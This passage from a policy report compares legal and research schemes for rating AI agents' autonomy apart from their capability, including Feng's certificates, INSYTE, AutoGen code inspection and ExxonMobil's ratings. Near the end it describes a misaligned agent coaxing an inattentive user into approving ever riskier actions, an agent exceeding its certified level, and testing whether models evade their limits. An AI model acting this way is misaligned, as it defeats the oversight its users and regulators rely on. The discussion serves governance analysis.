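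The reply is that the harm comes from the lack of review, whatever made the decision. If a database wrongly lists a paid debt as unpaid, a two-line formula will refuse that person as surely as a language model will. OQ complained partly because she believed some of SCHUFA's data was wrong, and a person who chose a cut-off last year could not have known about her file. A capability test might exclude weak software, even though its unreviewed decisions can do the same harm.

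Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, including by systems that fall outside the AI Act. A bank that avoids the Act by arguing that its logistic regression isn't AI must still comply with Article 22.

The lenders' argument is a better case for reducing the duties on simple rules than for exempting them from the law. A rejected applicant can understand a published rule that requires two years' residence and immediately see whether the lender applied it correctly. An explanation of a model with thousands of inputs takes more work to write and is harder to trust. A legislator could therefore keep both under the law and require less paperwork for the simple rule.

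An exemption for fixed cut-offs would also cover more than simple rules. A bank may "refuse anyone below 620", but the credit score may come from a statistical model that neither the applicant nor the bank can inspect. Colorado's October draft lets businesses use consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence against material influence. If that includes cut-offs on a credit score, a bank there could escape the law by always following the score, although in the EU that is the reason the score counts as a decision.

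## Proposals for definitions that keep autonomy and capability apart

Laws on automated decisions about people depend on whether a person took a real part in a particular decision, so they don't need a scale of autonomy. A rule that imposed more duties on AI agents the more they do alone would need such a scale, and researchers have proposed several since 2025. Many aim to separate delegated authority from capability, but scores are hard to assign because a test of what an agent does alone easily turns into a test of how capable it is.

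### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues base their levels of autonomy on the user's role. To illustrate the levels, they ask one agent to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, keeping the request and the agent's model, tools and computer the same at every level.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plans and directs all the work |
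| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, divides the tasks and can take over at any time |
| L3, consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for the user's views | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4, approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen | Supplies passwords and signs off consequential actions |
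| L5, observer | Produces the whole report alone | Reads the logs and can use an emergency off-switch |

To apply these levels, a regulator would have to watch an agent and its user at work, since neither the model nor the sales material shows who plans and who can take over. A statute would also need to change Feng and colleagues' definition of the user, which allows the user to be another AI system. Under that definition, a firm could appoint a second model as the approver and claim L4 with no person involved.

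### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, or companies could issue them. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a set of arguments and evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for a better case. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

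Certificates could correct a weakness in AI companies' safety frameworks, many of which set thresholds based on whether a model can complete a dangerous task unaided. An agent that needs one click of approval would stay below such a threshold, but Feng and colleagues point out that it may be about as risky as an agent that needs no approval.

The proposed test for certificates, called an assisted evaluation, reintroduces capability because it sets an agent's level by how much help the agent needs to pass a set of tasks. The agent first attempts the tasks with no help, and counts as L5 if it reaches the pass mark. If it falls short, a person gives approvals, then advice, then more help, until it passes.

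Suppose the pass mark is 80%. A weak purchasing agent that scores 60% alone and 85% with advice gets L3. L3 is a sensible limit on what a firm should let the agent do, but it is a poor description of an agent that never asks for advice and places orders all night. A much better agent could also get L3 because its developer made it stop and wait for advice. The certificate doesn't distinguish the first agent, which needs a better model or closer supervision, from the second, which is already supervised.

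Developers could exploit the same feature. An agent needs more help when the tasks are harder or the pass mark is higher, and so gets a lower autonomy level. A developer who wants to look cautious would therefore ask for a difficult test. To prevent this, the issuer should choose the tasks, though an issuer that competes for developers' fees might be reluctant to choose tasks its customers dislike.

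### Profiles with several scales

A single level can't show both how freely an agent works and how much it can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four scales:

- autonomy, from A.0 to A.5;
- efficacy, meaning the agent's power to affect its environment;
- goal complexity, from a single direct aim to goals that the agent sets for itself;
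- generality, the range of tasks it can handle.

AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, A.3. The two differ on the other scales because AlphaGo can only play Go and can't affect anything outside the game. Waymo's robotaxi scores higher than both on autonomy and efficacy, but lower than Claude on generality.

However, the scales don't correspond to capability and delegated authority. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the "capacity to perform actions without external direction or control", but their autonomy levels mostly describe how closely a person is involved. Their efficacy scale includes permissions as well as skill. One of their examples contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute them, but the same model could do both jobs.

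A regulator would need test results for goals and generality, and would have to inspect the tools, surroundings and supervision of each deployment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend regular reassessment because a new tool can change an agent's profile. An agent with intermediate impact has an efficacy score of E.4 in a physical environment but E.3 in a "mediated" one, where it acts only through people. A firm could therefore lower an agent's score by one level by adding a technician who presses a button whenever the agent says to. An agent that transfers money by itself fits neither category, because it needs no human go-between and touches no physical object.

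*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) criticises this scheme for merging freedom from intervention with freedom from oversight. Its framework scores eight features of a system from 0 to 5 and plots them on a radar chart. Two features describe the system's design (how loosely its makers specified the task, and how well it adapts). Two describe the breadth and depth of its functions, and two describe how varied its environment is and how quickly that environment changes. The last two are independence from intervention and from oversight. Scoring these separately is useful because the law may still require someone to watch a system that rarely needs correcting.

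Porter and colleagues call the last two features "operational independence", which they define as a system's "capacity and delegated authority" to work without human control. The oversight scale comes closer to measuring delegated authority. It runs from constant monitoring, through a check after each mission, to an audit only when something has gone wrong. The intervention scale measures how much help a system "requires", so it has the same flaw as the assisted evaluation. The weak model in arrangement (d) places orders unattended and nobody at the firm ever intervenes, but it would score low on independence because it would need frequent intervention to function adequately.

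INSYTE's eight features, with six levels each, give 6^8, or about 1.7 million, possible patterns. A legislator could not attach duties to each pattern and would have to set thresholds on one or two scales. Users also score the system as they intend to deploy it, so INSYTE in practice tests the design. A company could describe monitoring that never takes place, and an inspector would have to visit to find out. Of the 16 researchers and practitioners who tried the framework, 15 thought it could be useful in their work, but none was a lawyer.

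Users can also disagree about scores in good faith. In an older study of several classification frameworks, CSET found that people rated a system's impact consistently but struggled with every framework to assign the correct level of autonomy. They did better when the levels had descriptive names, such as "perception", "decision" and "action", than when they were labelled "low", "medium" and "high".

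Specialists also have trouble comparing scales. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) used both Feng's levels (L) and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's (A) to select 30 products, and treated A.3 as equivalent to L2. But an A.3 system does most tasks itself and needs a person only for critical decisions, which sounds closer to L3 or L4. A law that referred to "level 3 autonomy" would have to name the scale.

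### Reading the code

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, avoid testing the agent at all. They inspect the software that connects a model to its tools, and rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher:

- the actions available, from conversation only to running any code;
- the environment, from a restricted one to full access to the computer and the internet;
- orchestration, meaning whether the developer fixed the sequence of steps or limited their number;
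- human involvement, from asking a person at every step to never asking;
- observability, from explanations that a user can follow to no logs.

They tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. AutoGen has a setting for human input with three values: always, only to end the task, and never. Seven of the ten got the highest rating for working without a person.

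This method excludes capability almost entirely. Replacing a strong model with a weak one leaves every rating unchanged, so arrangements (c) and (d) in the purchasing office would be rated the same. A regulator could use the ratings to see what the developer has allowed the agent to do, but would need separate tests to find out whether it does the work well.

The regulator would also need the source code, which companies may not want to hand over, and reviewers who agree on how to read it. Three researchers scored each application, and their agreement was 0.64 overall, 0.65 for human involvement and only 0.30 for actions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on actions was low partly because developers can add tools from outside AutoGen. The applications Dream Team and GraphRAG each had one sub-agent that consulted a person and others that ran without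 one, yet Dream Team got the highest rating for working without a person and GraphRAG got the lowest.

That suggests a developer could easily cheat by adding one sub-agent that chats with the user while the rest do the work. A user could also write a short script that answers "yes" to every request, and the script wouldn't appear in the developer's code. Feng and colleagues make the related criticism that code doesn't show how users and agents actually interact.

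### One coding agent, with and without approvals

Suppose a programmer uses an agent built with AutoGen to repair faulty software in two sessions. The agent plans the repair, edits files and can run any command. It has a web browser, a step limit and a log, and it works in a container that stops it from directly changing the rest of the computer. In one session the programmer approves every command, and in the other the agent never asks for approval.

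| Scheme | Approves every command | No approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, by their descriptions | Low | L3 or L4 if the programmer is present; L5 only if nobody can redirect the agent |
| Feng and colleagues, by assisted evaluation | Probably L4 | L5, if it passes the tasks alone |
| Cihon and colleagues, actions | Higher | Higher |
| Environment | Middle | Middle |
| Orchestration | Middle | Middle |
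| Human involvement | Lower | Higher |
| Observability | Middle | Middle |

The two versions of Feng's scheme give different levels for the agent in the first session. Under the descriptions, the agent is rated low because it asks before every command. In an assisted evaluation, it would fail the round without a user because it would stop at its first command, then pass once someone began clicking "approve". Approvals are the mark of L4, so the agent would be rated near the top of the scale unless the evaluators noticed from their records how often it had asked. A law that used these levels would have to include a measure of how often the agent asks as well as the kind of help it gets.

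Code inspection identifies the difference correctly, since only one of the five ratings changes. But in AutoGen, an agent set to "always" ask can still carry on after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. Neither scheme shows whether the programmer reads the commands before approving them. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for L4 agents.

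### Rating capability and permission separately

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by a team at ExxonMobil, rates each system's capability from C1 to C5 and its "allowed autonomy", which is close to delegated authority, from A1 to A5. Reviewers assess capability first, because it sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow. They then choose a level up to that maximum, depending on the possible harm, whether anyone can reverse it, and who is accountable.

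The company runs two systems with less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It has C4 capability, meaning it can plan and complete work from a general goal, but people supervise it at A3 because a badly run repair can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks at A3, but the company limits it to giving advice, at A2, because installing wrongly sized equipment down a well is irreversible. The company can move the first system between A2 and A3 without reassessing its capability.

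The ceiling partly addresses over-trust, which most other schemes miss. Zheng and colleagues base capability levels on whether a system can reason, plan and use tools, but they don't require it to be accurate. The weak purchasing model plans and uses tools, so it might qualify for C4, and therefore for unsupervised work, despite its pricing mistakes. The reviewers would have to catch this when they judge the risk. A regulator could read both ratings and the reasons for them, but the company that wants to use the system assigns them, and it could overrate the system's capability to justify giving it more freedom.

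*ARC* (2026), a proposal for robots, rates capability and permission separately and uses evidence to link them. It calls confusing the two a "category error", since a robot fit to run alone in a warehouse may not be fit to do so in a care home. To earn a higher level of permission, a robot must complete more supervised hours with fewer interventions and show that its fallback works. This resembles California's staged permits for driverless cars. An operator could reduce the number of interventions by telling supervisors not to step in, so an inspector would also need to see near misses.

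Not everyone has adopted the distinction between autonomy and capability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, still defines autonomy as an agent's "capacity to operate without external guidance". Official texts have adopted parts of the distinction. Singapore's voluntary framework for agents adapts Feng's levels, and the UK's vehicle law tests a car's ability separately from whether anyone is driving or watching it. The ExxonMobil scheme and *ARC* have no legal force.

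### Permissions that change after approval

Product law usually classifies a product once, before it is sold, but a user can change an agent's permissions several times in an hour. For similar reasons, Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Toward Adaptive Categories* that fixed risk tiers and levels of autonomy are no longer sufficient on their own. They propose tracking decision authority, process autonomy and accountability as dimensions along which a system can move. Feng's certificates would need renewal whenever a developer added a tool, possibly every week for a coding agent that accepts plug-ins.

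A law can deal with this by attaching duties to a configuration, meaning a particular combination of model, tools, limits and approval steps. Few duties would apply to the coding agent while its user approves each command. If the user turned approvals off, duties to keep logs and limit the agent's access would begin immediately. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reads existing law in a similar way. It treats data protection and security rules as limits on which systems an agent may access, and rules that reserve decisions for people as limits on the agent's autonomy.

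Such a law depends on a log that shows, for each action, which permissions were in force, who had granted them and whether anyone approved the action. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes levels that the log could include. An actor at A1 can only analyse and propose, at A2 it needs approval before any consequential action, at A3 it acts alone within set bounds, and at A4 it can also pass bounded authority to other agents. Because the scheme records permission for an action separately from these levels, a firm could allow an agent to take part in payments but keep it at A1. The log must be kept where the agent can't edit it. Even then, inspectors would learn about most breaches only afterwards.

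The problem is harder when users can change a setting after certification. The maker can honestly certify the coding agent with approvals on, and the customer can turn them off the same day. Staufer and colleagues assessed configurable products by the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. If a regulator did the same with permissions, the certificate would reflect the most freedom the settings allow, and a maker who wanted a lower level would have to remove the option to turn approvals off.

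The drawback is that almost every coding agent with an "approve everything" switch would get the top level, including those whose users never touch it. A certificate could instead state both the default level and the maximum, with the extra duties falling on whoever goes beyond the default. Defaults deserve this attention because most developers in a study by Cihon and colleagues kept AutoGen's default settings, although one application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protected container. A certificate cannot bind someone who downloads an open model and writes the surrounding software from scratch, so only a duty on the user would cover that case.

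Voluntary disclosure would not give regulators enough information. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 products.

### Agents that exceed their level

A capable agent may exceed the autonomy level on its certificate, as in the stolen-password example. Feng and colleagues describe a slower way this could happen, in which a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, persuades an inattentive user to approve increasingly risky actions. Each action in the log would then have a valid approval.

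So even a law about delegated authority has to require capability tests, to determine how strong the controls must be. For a weak model, an instruction to ask before acting and a locked setting may be enough. For a model that is good at finding security flaws, the limits should be in systems the model can't reach, and testers should try to get it to break those limits. The test results can't be a permanent guarantee, since the developer may replace the model soon afterwards.

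### Two thresholds

These problems are a reason to set separate thresholds for capability and delegated authority, each with its own duties. A rule that applied only to systems that passed both would exclude a powerful model that has little delegated authority but could be stolen, and a weak model that spends money unattended.

| | Little delegated authority | Much delegated authority |
|---|---|---|
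| Less capable model | No special duties | Duties on the user: show that the model is good enough for the task, set limits, keep logs, and have someone able to stop it |
| Highly capable model | Duties on the developer: protect the model from theft and test whether it can evade its limits | Both sets of duties |

The purchasing model in (a), which only drafts orders, belongs in the bottom left if it is a frontier model. The weak model in (d) belongs in the top right. The developer of a frontier model would keep all its duties if an approval button were added, and a firm could not escape its own duties by choosing a weaker model.

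Capability thresholds already exist, but they rely on training compute and benchmarks and have the faults of those measures. A threshold for delegated authority needs a measure that an inspector can check. For spending, it could be the most money an agent can commit before a person next reviews its work. If an agent can place 20 orders an hour of up to 5,000 euros each, and someone reviews its work every eight hours, it could commit 800,000 euros between reviews. A firm might divide the job among ten agents to stay under the threshold, so the rule would have to add together the amounts that agents doing the same work can commit. It would also have to count only reviews that take place, or a firm could lower the figure by scheduling hourly checks that nobody carries out.

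Money is a poor measure for a coding agent, which may do most harm by deleting a database or publishing a password. Reversibility may work better. Zheng and colleagues regard an agent's changes to a source-code repository as reversible, because the system keeps earlier versions, but not its commands to a chemical plant. But restoring an old version of the code doesn't recover data that the faulty version has already sent to customers.
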